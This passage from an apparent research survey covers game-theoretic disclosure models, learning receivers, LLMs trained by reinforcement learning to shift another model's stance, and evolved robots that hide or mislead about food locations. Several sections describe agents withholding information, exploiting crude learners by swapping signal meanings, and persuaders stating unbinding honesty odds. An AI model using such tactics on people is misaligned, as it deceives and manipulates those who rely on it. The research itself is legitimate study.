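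A graph then shows which rule is best. The horizontal axis is the judge's probability of guilt, and the vertical axis is the prosecutor's payoff, 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal. The graph is flat at 0 until 0.5, where it jumps to 1. A rule that leads the judge to one of two beliefs corresponds to a straight line between two points on the graph, and the line's height at 0.3 on the horizontal axis is the conviction rate. Full disclosure joins the point at 0 to the point at 1, which gives a conviction rate of 0.3. The best rule joins the point at 0 to the top of the jump at 0.5, which gives 0.6, the highest rate any such line can give.

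Repeating this for every starting probability traces out the concave envelope, the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph and never bends upwards. Here the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the probability of guilt goes from 0 to 0.5, and stays at 1 after that. The sender gains by revealing something at any starting probability where the envelope is higher than the graph. If the starting probability were 0.6, the judge would convict without hearing anything, so the prosecutor would have no reason to investigate.

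The shape of the graph determines how much the sender reveals. If it curves upwards everywhere, full disclosure is best, which is the scout's situation on the track. If it curves downwards everywhere, the sender does best to reveal nothing, because the losses from bad news outweigh the gains from good news. Partial withholding tends to help the sender when the receiver's choice jumps at some threshold and the starting belief is on the side that is worse for the sender. Many tasks have this form, since a partner often has to decide whether to help or whether to accept an offer.

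Kamenica and Gentzkow list real situations that come close to commitment. Schools decide how coarse their grades will be before they know how students will do, and medical researchers register the design of a trial before they enrol anyone. A program that no longer learns also follows a fixed rule, but this helps the sender only if the receiver knows the rule. Even where commitment is impossible, the model gives an upper limit on what a sender can gain from any form of communication with the same receiver, which for the prosecutor is 60 percent.

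### Why evidence brings everything out

In verifiable disclosure, the sender makes no commitment but has evidence. It can show the evidence or stay silent, but it can't fake anything.

Suppose the scout finds a patch of food whose quality is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The scout can send its partner a photo that reveals the quality, or send nothing. The partner brings equipment in proportion to the quality it expects, and the scout always wants more equipment. The partner would learn nothing from words alone, because the scout would praise every patch.

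Suppose the scout sent photos only of patches better than 0.5. Patches without a photo would then have an average quality of 0.25, so a scout at a patch of quality 0.4 would do better to send the photo. If the scout sends photos of all patches above 0.25, the average for patches without one falls to 0.125, and the scout should send photos of patches above that too. The argument repeats until only the worst patch goes without a photo. Economists call this unravelling. Smith gives the same argument in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* for students deciding whether to disclose their grades.

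Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but can't misreport it. The salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase, as long as the buyer takes any precise evidence into account. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument.

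The proof uses the same averaging constraint as the prosecutor example. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he would never make a report that left the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full truth would. But across all cases, the buyer's estimates must average out to the true average. If they are never too low, they can never be too high either, so they are always right.

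Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If the buyer can take in only three of ten test results, the salesman shows the best three, and the buyer concludes that the other seven are no better than the worst of those shown. The buyer isn't fooled but has less information than all ten results would give. Limits on how much can be communicated can therefore lead to selective reporting even when the receiver is fully sceptical.

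### When silence has an innocent explanation

Unravelling requires the buyer to know that the salesman has something to hide. Milgrom acknowledges that his model lets the buyer verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know", which is rarely possible.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. In Smith's presentation of Dye's model, the manager sometimes has no information and can't prove that. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent, because their silence could also mean they have no information.

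Suppose the scout's camera fails on half of all mornings and its partner can't check. The scout sends a photo if the quality is above some threshold T and otherwise stays silent. At the threshold, it must be indifferent between the two, so T has to equal the average quality on silent mornings. The camera fails with probability 0.5, and the average quality is then 0.5. The scout has a photo but hides it with probability 0.5T, and the average quality is then T/2. So

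T = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5T × T/2) / (0.5 + 0.5T),

which simplifies to T² + 2T − 1 = 0. The solution is T = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The scout hides the worst 41 percent of the patches it photographs.

For a camera that fails with probability p, the same calculation gives T = √p / (1 + √p).

| Chance that the camera fails | Patches the scout hides | Mornings with no photo | Share of silent mornings on which the scout is hiding a photo |
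|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | quality below 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | quality below 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 50% | quality below 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | quality below 0.49 | 95% | 5% |

Even a slight chance that the sender has nothing to show lets it withhold often. With a camera that fails one morning in a hundred, the scout is silent one morning in ten, and nine in ten of those silences are deliberate. As failures become more common, the scout hides more, but each silence is less likely to be deliberate. A high rate of silence is therefore poor evidence of withholding unless we also know how often the sender had something to show.

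Smith notes that the sender might instead be informed but unable to convey its information credibly. Trained agents can have many innocent reasons like this for not disclosing information, such as never having learned to use the channel. If a partner meets many agents and can't tell which ones failed to learn, those agents make it easier for the others to withhold information.

The scout may also disclose only some patches because sending a photo lowers its payoff. If the reduction is c, in the same units as quality, the scout hides patches of quality below 2c. For example, when c is 0.1, the partner takes silence to mean an average quality of 0.1. A scout at a patch of quality 0.2 would end up with the same payoff if it sent a photo, since 0.2 minus 0.1 is 0.1. Averaged over all patches, photos don't change the quality the partner expects, so the scout would be better off if it could commit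 to never sending any.

Real managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain. Smith suggests they may want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear lawsuits if they stay silent. Both depend on what happens after the current exchange, which the models leave out.

### Can a receiver that learns replace commitment?

A judge who hears the same prosecutor in thousands of cases can learn how often the accusations were right without seeing the prosecutor's rule. If the prosecutor starts to accuse too many innocent people, the judge will eventually stop convicting, so the prosecutor has a reason to keep to the rule even though nobody enforces it.

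Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, worked out when this reasoning holds. In each round of their repeated game, the receiver uses only its experience of earlier rounds to decide how it will respond to every possible message. The sender then picks a rule for that round, sees the state and sends a message. Since the sender never commits and the receiver never sees the rule, cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion become the same game.

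How well the sender can do depends on the receiver's regret, which is how much more total reward the receiver would have earned by using the best fixed reply to each message. A receiver is a no-regret learner if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the game lasts long enough, the sender can use one fixed rule throughout to get arbitrarily close to its best result under full commitment against such a receiver. The prosecutor's conviction rate can then approach 60 percent, whereas a single round of cheap talk yields no convictions.

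Convergence can be slow. Suppose the judge's share of correct verdicts is one percentage point below what the best fixed replies would have achieved. Under Lin and Chen's formula, the prosecutor can then count on a conviction rate of about 45 percent. A judge who is almost indifferent between convicting and acquitting can acquit often with little loss of accuracy, so the prosecutor has to make accusations more reliable by accusing about 32 percent of innocent defendants instead of 43 percent.

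The sender may also do better than under commitment if the receiver learns in a crude way. Many standard no-regret algorithms favour whichever action would have earned the most in total since the start, given the message. An example adapted from Lin and Chen shows how a sender can exploit this. The food is at site A or site B with equal probability. The partner earns 1 for finding the food at B, a tiny reward for finding it at A, −1 for going to the wrong site, and nothing for staying home. If the partner stays home, the scout gains 2 when the food is at B and loses 2 when it is at A. Otherwise the scout gets nothing. Under commitment, the scout can't average more than zero, because its partner goes to B whenever B is the more likely site.

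The scout honestly shows blue for A and red for B for the first half of the game, then swaps the colours. When the partner sees blue, going to A soon looks bad, because the tiny rewards from the first half don't outweigh the new losses. But going to B on blue still has a terrible record from the first half, so the partner stays home, although the food is now at B. On red, the partner keeps going to B because of its earlier successes there, and the scout neither gains nor loses. Over the whole game, the scout averages nearly 0.5 per round.

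A receiver can protect itself with a stronger kind of learning, called no-swap-regret learning. The receiver also checks whether it would have done better by replacing one action with another every time it chose the first. The partner in the example would notice that whenever it stayed home on blue, it should have gone to B. Lin and Chen proved that, against such a receiver, the sender's average payoff can exceed its commitment payoff by at most an amount that shrinks to zero, even if the sender knows the receiver's algorithm.

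These results assume that the probabilities of the states never change, that the sender knows them and both sides' rewards, and that the receiver has no private information. They also concern what a sender could achieve by planning, and don't establish whether a sender that is still learning would find such a rule.

### Why a learning sender may miss the best rule

Calvano and colleagues argue that their Q-learning sender can implement only cheap talk. The receiver can't tell when the sender is trying a message at random, so the sender learns only what happens when it departs from its rule unnoticed. To find the best rule under commitment, it would need to learn what happens when the receiver responds to a change in the rule.

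The sender also learns about each state separately. Suppose a Q-learning prosecutor happens to be using the 60 percent rule. In its table, accusing an innocent defendant has a value of 1, because the judge convicts after every accusation, and clearing the defendant has a value of 0. The prosecutor therefore accuses more innocent people. Once it accuses more than three in seven of them, a judge who tracks its behavior stops convicting anyone, including the guilty. The prosecutor records that loss under "guilty" as well, but nothing in its table links the loss to its accusations of innocent defendants.

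Results from the track give some evidence for this argument. A scout that can commit to a rule does best there with full honesty, but the biased scout in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues never settled on that rule.

The two papers don't contradict each other. Lin and Chen's sender keeps its rule fixed while a slower receiver learns it, whereas the Q-learning sender tries to maximize the immediate reward from each message. A learner that tested whole rules, keeping each one until the receiver had adapted, might find the rule that is best under commitment, but neither paper tests such a learner. Repetition alone is probably not enough, because the sender's training also has to account for how its current messages affect its later credibility.

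### Training a language model to persuade

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) evaluates language models against persuasion theory. One model, the sender, tries to persuade another, the receiver, to agree with a claim. The receiver states its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the sender's score is the change in that position. The claims come from four collections of human arguments, including debate sites and a Reddit forum. The 475 test cases use either a single message or three rounds.

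DeepSeek-R1 was the most persuasive of the seven senders tested when the receiver was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It gained 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 over three rounds, compared with 0.06 and 0.62 for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't measure what current models can do.

Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 2,700 cases. The reward was the change in the receiver's position, and only the sender learned. The table gives the sender's average gains before and after training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. A second method, GRPO, gave similar results.

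| Receiver | One message, before | One message, after | Three rounds, before | Three rounds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Training helped against all three receivers, including the two that the sender had not encountered in training, so what it learned was not specific to one model. Over three rounds, the trained sender came close to the untrained Llama-3.3-70B, which gained 0.44. But the choice of receiver mattered far more than training. Even before the sender was trained, a single message moved Mistral-7B by 1.21 points.

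These gains probably don't come from skilful withholding. A rational receiver's beliefs can't rise on average, whatever the sender's rule. Its actions can still shift in the sender's favour on average, as the judge's do, because a small change in belief may change a verdict. But a rating on a seven-point scale follows belief much more closely than a verdict does, so an average rise of more than a point suggests that the receiver was too easily convinced. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models are imperfect stand-ins for rational receivers. However, they also had 45 people review 149 transcripts, and concluded from the ratings that the Llama receiver changed its mind in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts.

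The training didn't test commitment either. The receiver was frozen, so it could never learn to distrust the sender, and misleading it had no later consequences for the sender. Cheng and You also didn't measure directly how much the sender held back, but estimated it from how similar the sender's messages were to one another. Larger models varied their messages more as the exchange went on, which they interpret as adaptive disclosure. But a model can vary its arguments without revealing anything new, or repeat itself after it has revealed everything.

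He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, tried to replace commitment with a statement inside the message. The persuader says how honest it is likely to be. A model selling a car, for instance, might say there is an 80 percent chance that it will lie if the car is bad. The other model can then work out how far to trust the sales pitch. When DeepSeek-V3.1 did this with explicit calculations, it won acceptance in 98 percent of cases on average, compared with 83 percent when it used the method in ordinary prose and 58 percent for a simple appeal. However, nothing binds the persuader to the odds it states, so the statement is cheap talk. A persuader that always lies about bad cars could state the same 80 percent, and a buyer who believed the figure would trust the pitch too much.

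## What do trained agents tell partners whose interests they partly share?

The lookup-table agents on the track learned to communicate about as well as theory allows, and sometimes better. Neural networks did worse at first. In two 2018 papers, self-interested networks could send messages without penalty in games where talking could have helped everyone, but they made almost no use of the channel. A 2021 paper found that partly opposed agents did communicate, and it attributed part of the earlier failure to the rules of the game.

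### Bargaining over items with hidden values

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had two agents divide a pool of three kinds of item. Each agent had a private value between 0 and 10 for each kind. The agents took turns proposing a split until one accepted the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The turn limit varied at random, so neither agent could count on making the last offer.

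The agents had up to two ways to communicate. The proposal channel showed each agent the split its partner had just proposed. Proposals were binding, because the game carried out any split the partner accepted. The linguistic channel carried nonbinding messages, each a short string of symbols with no preset meaning. With the proposal channel off, the agents still made proposals, but each had to accept or refuse its partner's without seeing it.

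Self-interested agents, which earned only the value of their own items, used the proposal channel to reach fair splits, but the symbols didn't help them. Cao and colleagues also trained prosocial agents, each of which received the pair's combined reward. The table shows the pair's total as a share of the highest total possible.

| | No channel | Symbols only |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested agents | 0.77 | 0.75 |
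| Prosocial agents | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Cao and colleagues took this as a sign that language needs cooperation to emerge. But most of the improvement from sharing the reward did not depend on language. Sharing the reward raised the score from 0.77 to 0.95 even when the agents had no communication channel, and letting them exchange symbols added only 0.04.

A rough calculation shows why communication could add so little. If all values from 0 to 10 are equally likely, an item is worth 5 on average to a given agent and about 6.8 to whichever agent values it more. Suppose one agent keeps every kind of item it values above 5 and leaves the rest to its partner. The average item is then worth about 6.4 to the agent that gets it, which is 93 percent of the maximum. An agent that cares about the total can therefore get close to the maximum without learning anything about its partner's values.

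If one agent takes the whole pool, the score is about 73 percent. The self-interested pairs scored only a little higher, so they had far more to gain from talking than the prosocial pairs did, but their communication was less useful.

Their incentives explain some of this. An agent that wants as many items as possible would like its partner to think it values everything highly, so a claim to value cherries at 9 isn't credible. A claim to prefer cherries to peppers is more believable, for the same reason that the seller with two goods could credibly say which was better. The payoffs may therefore have allowed some honest communication that the agents never learned. Cao and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the agents played one-shot games, since an agent loses nothing later by misleading a partner it won't meet again. In a further experiment, one agent bargained with a community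 of more and less prosocial partners, and knowing which partner it faced could help it negotiate.

### How much reward must the agents share?

Cao and colleagues compared no sharing with complete sharing, but the track model from earlier can also handle the cases in between. Suppose each robot's loss now includes its partner's loss, multiplied by a weight w between 0 and 1. The scout's favourite stopping point moves from θ + b to θ + b/(1 + w). The partner's moves from θ to θ + wb/(1 + w). The gap between them is then

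b · (1 − w)/(1 + w).

With b = 0.3, the robots can't communicate at all if w is 0. Raising w to 0.2 narrows the gap to 0.2, below the limit of 0.25, so a code with two intervals becomes possible. Three intervals require a weight of about 0.57, and full honesty requires complete sharing. Even a modest share of a partner's reward can therefore allow some communication where there would otherwise be only babbling, at least in equilibrium.

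Sharing the reward also changes what the agents do with the information. In the negotiation game, a prosocial agent that learns its partner's values uses them to find a better split for both, whereas a self-interested agent could use them to claim more for itself. An experiment that shares the reward between both agents can't show whether talk became worthwhile because the speaker changed or because the listener did. Making only one of them prosocial could separate the two effects.

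### Talk in social dilemmas

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested cheap talk in two video-game-like worlds where agents earn reward by collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river, which earns them no direct reward. In Harvest, the agents can exhaust a shared supply of apples. Each agent saw only part of the map and earned only its own reward. The group did best if everyone cooperated, but each agent could gain in the short run by leaving the effort to others.

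At every step, each agent could send one symbol, which all the others saw at the next step. When the agents learned what to send from the game's reward alone, they showed almost no sign of using the symbols to coordinate. A listener's next action was nearly unrelated to the symbol it had just received.

This silence is weaker evidence of withholding than it may seem. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) distinguishes cooperation failures caused by missing information from those caused by unenforceable promises. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players may know everything about the game, yet neither can rely on the other's promise to cooperate, because each does better by breaking it. Cleanup has both problems. An agent that doesn't mention apples another can't see could be withholding information. But an agent might also not bother to say "I'll clean the river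 next" because no listener has reason to rely on it. The negotiation game avoided this second problem because its proposals were binding.

Jaques and colleagues then added a reward for influence. After an agent sends a message, the training program compares the listener's probabilities of taking each action with what they would have been on average across the messages the agent could have sent. The bigger the difference, the bigger the reward. For message m and listener's action a, the influence on one listener is

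Σ p(a|m) · log₂ [ p(a|m) / p(a) ],

where the sum runs over the listener's possible actions and both probabilities take what the listener itself observes as given. The speaker's influence reward adds this up over all listeners. Averaged over messages, it equals the mutual information between the message and the listener's action. Only the part of the network that chose messages received this reward. The part that chose actions still learned from apples alone.

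With the influence reward, agents learned faster and collected more apples as a group for most of training in both games. In Cleanup, agents did best when their messages were trained on influence alone. The agents' symbols also matched their own actions more consistently. That measure is open to the problem Lowe and colleagues found, since messages and actions came from shared layers of one network. But the agents without the influence reward had the same design and scored lower, so shared layers can't explain the whole difference.

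Listeners changed their behaviour only occasionally. A speaker's influence exceeded its own average on fewer than 10 percent of steps, and messages predicted listeners' actions well only on those steps. Jaques and colleagues suggest that listeners paid attention to a message when it was useful and otherwise ignored it.

In an earlier version of the experiment, which had no message channel, an agent rewarded for influence learned to signal through its movement. It moved only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still, so other agents could infer from its movement that there was an apple outside their view. An agent that sends no messages may therefore still reveal information through its actions.

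### Why a reward for influence is not a reward for honesty

The formula measures how far a message changes the listener's behaviour, whether or not the change is good for the listener. It has no term for the state of the world. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence through actions can be uncooperative, but argue that messages are safer because a listener trained on its own reward can ignore them, and so should respond only to those that help it.

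The prosecutor and judge from the previous section show the limit of this argument. The judge is free to ignore every accusation and always gives the best reply. Since the verdict depends entirely on the message, the average influence reward is the number of bits it takes to describe the verdict.

| Innocent defendants accused | Conviction rate | Correct verdicts | Average influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
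| None (full disclosure) | 30% | 100% | 0.88 bits |
| 2 in 7 | 50% | 80% | 1.00 bits |
| 3 in 7 (best for the prosecutor) | 60% | 70% | 0.97 bits |

A prosecutor rewarded only for influence would accuse two in seven innocent defendants, because influence is greatest when the two verdicts are equally common. The judge would do better with this prosecutor than with none, when 70 percent of verdicts are correct, but worse than with an honest one. A listener that can stop listening can ensure only that messages don't leave it worse off on average, which falls far short of being told everything.

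Listeners also need time to learn which messages to ignore. Jaques and colleagues note that because their agents met repeatedly, a speaker that sent unreliable messages would lose its influence, but that this may not happen when agents meet only once.

They also report that agents who were influenced more tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Messages that helped listeners could explain this, but so could training settings that made learning go well and raised both influence and reward. The 100 conditions behind these figures differed in their training settings and random starting points. The message-swapping test that Lowe and colleagues recommend would be more reliable.

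### Varying the conflict on a circle

By 2020, Lazaridou and Baroni had described the negative results from both papers as a pattern. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues questioned that pattern in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), using a game in which they could set the degree of conflict directly. Lazaridou co-authored this paper and the two that reported the negative results.

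The game resembles the track, but bent into a circle. The scout sees its own target and sends a message, and its partner chooses a point on the circle. The partner's target is a fixed angle away from the scout's. This angle is the bias, which the researchers varied from 0° to 180° in steps of 30°. Each agent's loss is the distance, in degrees, between the chosen point and its own target. The targets coincide at 0° and are on opposite sides of the circle at 180°, where moving the point closer to one target moves it equally far from the other.

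Without information, each agent loses 90° on average. If the scout reported its target honestly, the partner would lose nothing and the scout would lose the full bias. Honesty is therefore better for the scout than babbling when the bias is 30° or 60°, equally good at 90°, and worse at 120° or more.

The trained networks roughly followed this pattern. They communicated at low biases, less as the bias grew, and hardly at all at 120° and above. At 120°, both agents could still have gained from communicating, since each would lose only 60° if the partner always stopped halfway between the two targets. But a partner that knew where the targets were would go straight to its own, so the scout had no reason to tell it.

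Noukhovitch and colleagues tracked the sum of the two agents' losses, which rose with the bias. The sum would rise even if communication were perfect, because at a bias of b degrees the two losses can never add up to less than b. Babbling gives a sum of 180° at every bias. At a bias of 60°, a sum of 60° means the agents are wasting nothing, while at a bias of 150°, even the lowest possible sum is close to babbling. The useful measure is therefore how much of the gap between b and 180° the agents close.

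At 180° the gap disappears, and we can't tell from the sum of the agents' losses whether any information got through. One agent might be gaining while the other loses. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore distinguish communication from manipulation, in which the sender changes the receiver's behaviour in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. A message that strongly affects behaviour could be either, so we have to look at each agent's loss separately.

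The networks' codes never settled. On a straight track, exaggeration eventually reaches the end, but on a circle the scout can keep shifting its messages in its own favour and the partner can keep correcting for the shift indefinitely. Calvano and colleagues studied a scout whose messages also kept changing meaning, and it seems to have been in a similar position.

### Does communication always fall as interests diverge?

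The Crawford–Sobel model's equilibria don't carry over to a circle, even though the circle results seem to confirm the model. On the track, each interval has to be longer than the one before. On a circle, the sequence of intervals eventually returns to the first, which would have to be longer than itself. Filipovich (2008), in *Divergencia de intereses e informatividad de los mensajes*, notes that no equilibrium on the circle divides it into intervals, and shows that the usual relation between bias and information can reverse.

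In Filipovich's example, the two targets are directly opposite each other on the circle. The scout sends the same message for any two opposite points, so its partner learns only that the target is at one of two places. The partner then picks at random one of the two points halfway between them. This is an equilibrium, and Filipovich considers it the most informative one conceivable because no message on the circle can pin down the target exactly. Filipovich also cites Spector's result that the equilibria do not approach full honesty as the bias on a circle shrinks towards zero.

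The example depends on squared losses. Under the code, both agents are always 90° from their targets. Under babbling they are also 90° away on average, but sometimes much closer and sometimes much further. Squaring penalises large misses more heavily, so the code reduces both agents' average loss by a quarter. Noukhovitch and colleagues used unsquared distance, which makes a constant 90° and an average of 90° equally bad. In their game the partner would learn a lot from the code but neither agent would benefit, so their agents had no reason to learn it.

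The rule that agents communicate less when they share less interest therefore describes the track and the agents trained on the circle well, but it isn't a general law. Condorelli and Furlan point out that nobody has worked out the equilibria of the circle game that Noukhovitch and colleagues used. Without those equilibria, researchers can't tell whether the networks revealed more or less than their incentives allowed, although they can for learners on the track.

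In a recent theoretical paper, Garrido-Merchán makes the stronger claim that the conflict between agents' objectives sets a hard limit on communication "that no architecture can exceed". This is right for learners that reach an equilibrium of the Crawford–Sobel game, where a wider channel or a bigger network won't help. But the scout in the 2026 study by Calvano and colleagues communicated more than the best equilibrium allows, because it never reached an equilibrium. The limit applies at equilibria, where learning can stop, and an agent that keeps learning may never reach one.

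### Were the failures due to incentives or to training?

The most direct evidence on the negotiation game comes from Noukhovitch and colleagues, who reran it and did not reproduce Cao and colleagues' result for talk. One of the two agents masked its proposals, so its partner learned little from them. The researchers concluded that talk emerges in this game only if both agents benefit from it. When they made a small change to the rule for ending a negotiation, self-interested agents began to communicate.

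The change suggests that incentives caused much of the original failure. Once the rules gave both selfish agents a reason to communicate, standard training methods could produce communication without making either agent prosocial. This is also evidence against the conclusion that language requires cooperation, if cooperation means sharing a reward. Training still mattered, since two attempts at much the same game had different results.

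The original rules may also have made learning hard, because a pair that failed to agree earned nothing, regardless of the messages they had exchanged. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a text version of the game for language models that removes this obstacle. Both agents submit a proposed split, and a fixed rule turns the two proposals into an outcome, so both get feedback every round.

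A variant called Trust-and-Split adds free conversation. Each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the better hand that round and 1 to the other. Suppose each agent has the better hand half the time. If they tell each other their hands truthfully and give every coin to the one that values it more, each averages 5 per coin, compared with 2.75 from an even split. But in any single round, the agent with the worse hand gets nothing by being honest. It benefits from honesty only if it expects the favour to be returned, so the game is a good test of Cao and colleagues' suspicion that one-shot play discourages talk.

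The social dilemmas are harder to interpret. The influence reward gave speakers a new reason to send messages that others would act on, and much quicker feedback than waiting for apples. Either could explain the improvement. Removing the influence reward once the agents have a working code could distinguish the two. If the agents kept using the code, the original problem was mostly finding one. If they stopped, or began sending misleading messages, their incentives had been against talking. Jaques and colleagues instead increased the weight on influence gradually during training, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

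## How do agents trained against rivals learn to hide what they know?

When interests conflict completely, an agent gains nothing by communicating. But a scout can't keep a secret from a rival just by leaving its lamp off, because the rival can also watch where the scout drives and how long it stays there. In one experiment, robots gave away the location of food before they had evolved any signal.

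### How random light became a clue

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) made simulated robots compete for food. Ten robots shared a square arena three metres wide, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. In a trial of 1,200 time steps, a robot gained a point for each step at the food and lost one for each step at the poison. Only eight robots could feed at once, and robots sometimes pushed each other away. Each robot could also, without penalty, switch on a blue light that the others could see.

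Each robot had a small neural network whose connection strengths were set by 33 genes, which were random in the first generation. In every generation, the researchers ranked all 1,000 robots (100 groups of ten) by their individual scores. They kept the best 200, recombined and mutated their genes, and assigned the offspring to new groups at random. They repeated this for 500 generations in each of 20 separate populations. Since group members were unrelated, a robot that led others to the food helped its competitors.

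In one version of the experiment, the robots' genes did not control their blue lights, which came on at random half the time. Yet after the second generation, blue light was always stronger near the food than elsewhere, because robots that found the food stayed there. After the ninth generation, robots reliably drove towards blue light.

In the main version, the genes also controlled the light. To measure how much information the light gave away, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them by how much blue they contained. Their index runs from 0, when the ranking gives no information about the direction of the food, to 1, when it predicts the direction perfectly. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. Picking one of four directions takes two bits, so the light supplied at most about a quarter of a bit.

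That was enough to crowd the food, and selection began to favour robots that kept their lights off there. The index fell steeply until about generation 46. Robots used their lights less everywhere, but especially near the food. After generation 52, they were less likely to light up at the food than at the poison.

Failed learning can't explain this silence, because these robots began by giving information away and evolved to give away less. The negotiating networks of the previous section, by contrast, began with meaningless symbols and may never have found a code. The version with random lights provides a baseline, and from generation 23 onwards its lights were always more informative than those the genes controlled.

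### Why the robots never went completely dark

The index never reached zero, which Mitri and colleagues attribute to feedback between how the robots lit up and how they responded to light. Lighting up at the food harms a robot only if others respond by coming over. As the lights became less informative, robots responded to them less, so lighting up did less harm. Selection against lighting up weakened until it only just offset the new mutations that restored the habit. The robots reached this balance after roughly 50 to 100 generations.

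The results fit this account loosely. Attraction to blue light fell between generations 36 and 200, as expected. Selection against lighting up at the food was also stronger when attraction was higher, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

A further test reduced the mutation rate a hundredfold from generation 250. Robots then lit up at the food 8 percent of the time instead of 12 percent, as the explanation predicts. But the group's lights revealed as much as before. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots had become better foragers, so more of them gathered at the food, and their greater number made up for each one lighting up less often.

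The robots also varied a lot around these averages. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent never lit up at the food, while 11.2 percent did so more than half the time. About a third steered away from blue light, and another third were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot. Someone who tested only a few robots could easily have concluded that the population was open or completely secretive.

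Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* described the robots' behavior as deception. Mitri and colleagues write of suppressing information, which seems a better description of what the robots did near the food. A robot that turns off its light there sends no false message, unless darkness has come to mean that there is no food. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory provides stronger evidence of deception.

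### Robots with relatives in the group

*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) used nearly the same arena but varied two conditions. Each group consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and the researchers chose parents from either the best individuals or the best groups. In each of the four combinations, they compared robots that could use their lights with robots whose lights were disabled.

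The lights raised group scores in three of the four combinations. When groups were made up of clones and selected as wholes, robots in 12 of 20 populations evolved to light up near the food and to approach blue light. In the other eight, they tended to light up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Populations that marked the food scored higher on average, 260 against 197, but no population switched from one code to the other in the last 200 generations, because changing either the signal or the response alone would have broken the code.

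The exception was groups of unrelated robots selected as individuals, as in the 2009 study, which did worse with lights than without. These robots tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of 20 populations they approached blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction evolved early, when robots lit up at random and the light showed where they had crowded around the food, and that robots then exploited it to draw competitors elsewhere. If so, the robots were doing more than withholding information, because they misled rivals with a signal that had come to indicate food. The receivers were slowly adapting, since their attraction to blue light fell over the last 200 generations.

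Among clones, a gene for lighting up at the food may reduce the feeding time of the robot that carries it, but it helps the nine other robots with the same gene. Genetic similarity therefore works much like the weight w that the previous section put on a partner's reward. The laboratory later tested intermediate values in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010), which evolved groups of eight robots at five levels of relatedness from 0 to 1, with 30 populations at each level. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably blue light indicated where the food was.

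In a control condition in this study, the robots could emit blue light but not see it. Among unrelated robots, the lights of the blind ones were more informative than those of the sighted ones. Because no blind robot could see the lights, there was no selection against accidental clues. The robots' secrecy was therefore a response to being observed by competitors, not a side effect of learning to forage.

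How often the robots used their lights was a poor guide to how much information they revealed. Overall, light use did not correlate significantly with relatedness. Populations that used their lights more often scored higher if the robots were clones (a correlation of 0.88) but lower if they were unrelated (−0.49). Counting an agent's messages therefore can't show whether it is withholding information.

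Living organisms show the same pattern. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports an evolution experiment on bacteria that coordinate by releasing a chemical signal. The less closely related the interacting cells were, the more their signalling broke down.

### A gate the agent controls

Reinforcement learning can produce a similar result within the lifetime of one network. *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) describes IC3Net, a system in which each agent can block its own messages. An agent's network summarises what it has seen in a list of numbers, its hidden state. At each step, a small additional network opens or closes a gate by setting it to 1 or 0. Every agent then receives the average of the others' hidden states, with zeros in place of any whose gate is closed. Training adjusts the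 gate by trial and error, according to the reward that follows.

An open gate transmits the agent's whole hidden state, so the agent can't share one fact and withhold another. It can communicate or stay silent, but it has no separate way to compose a vague or false message.

Singh and colleagues tested the gate in a game where several predators search a grid for a prey that doesn't move. Each predator loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey, and then earns a reward that depends on how many predators are there.

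| Setting | Reward per step, alone at the prey | Reward per step, three at the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.05 | 0.15 each |
| Mixed | 0.05 | 0.05 each |
| Competitive | 0.05 | about 0.017 each |

In the test of the gate, the prey was also a learning agent. It earned 0.05 per step until a predator caught it, and nothing afterwards. It couldn't move, so its only choice was whether to transmit.

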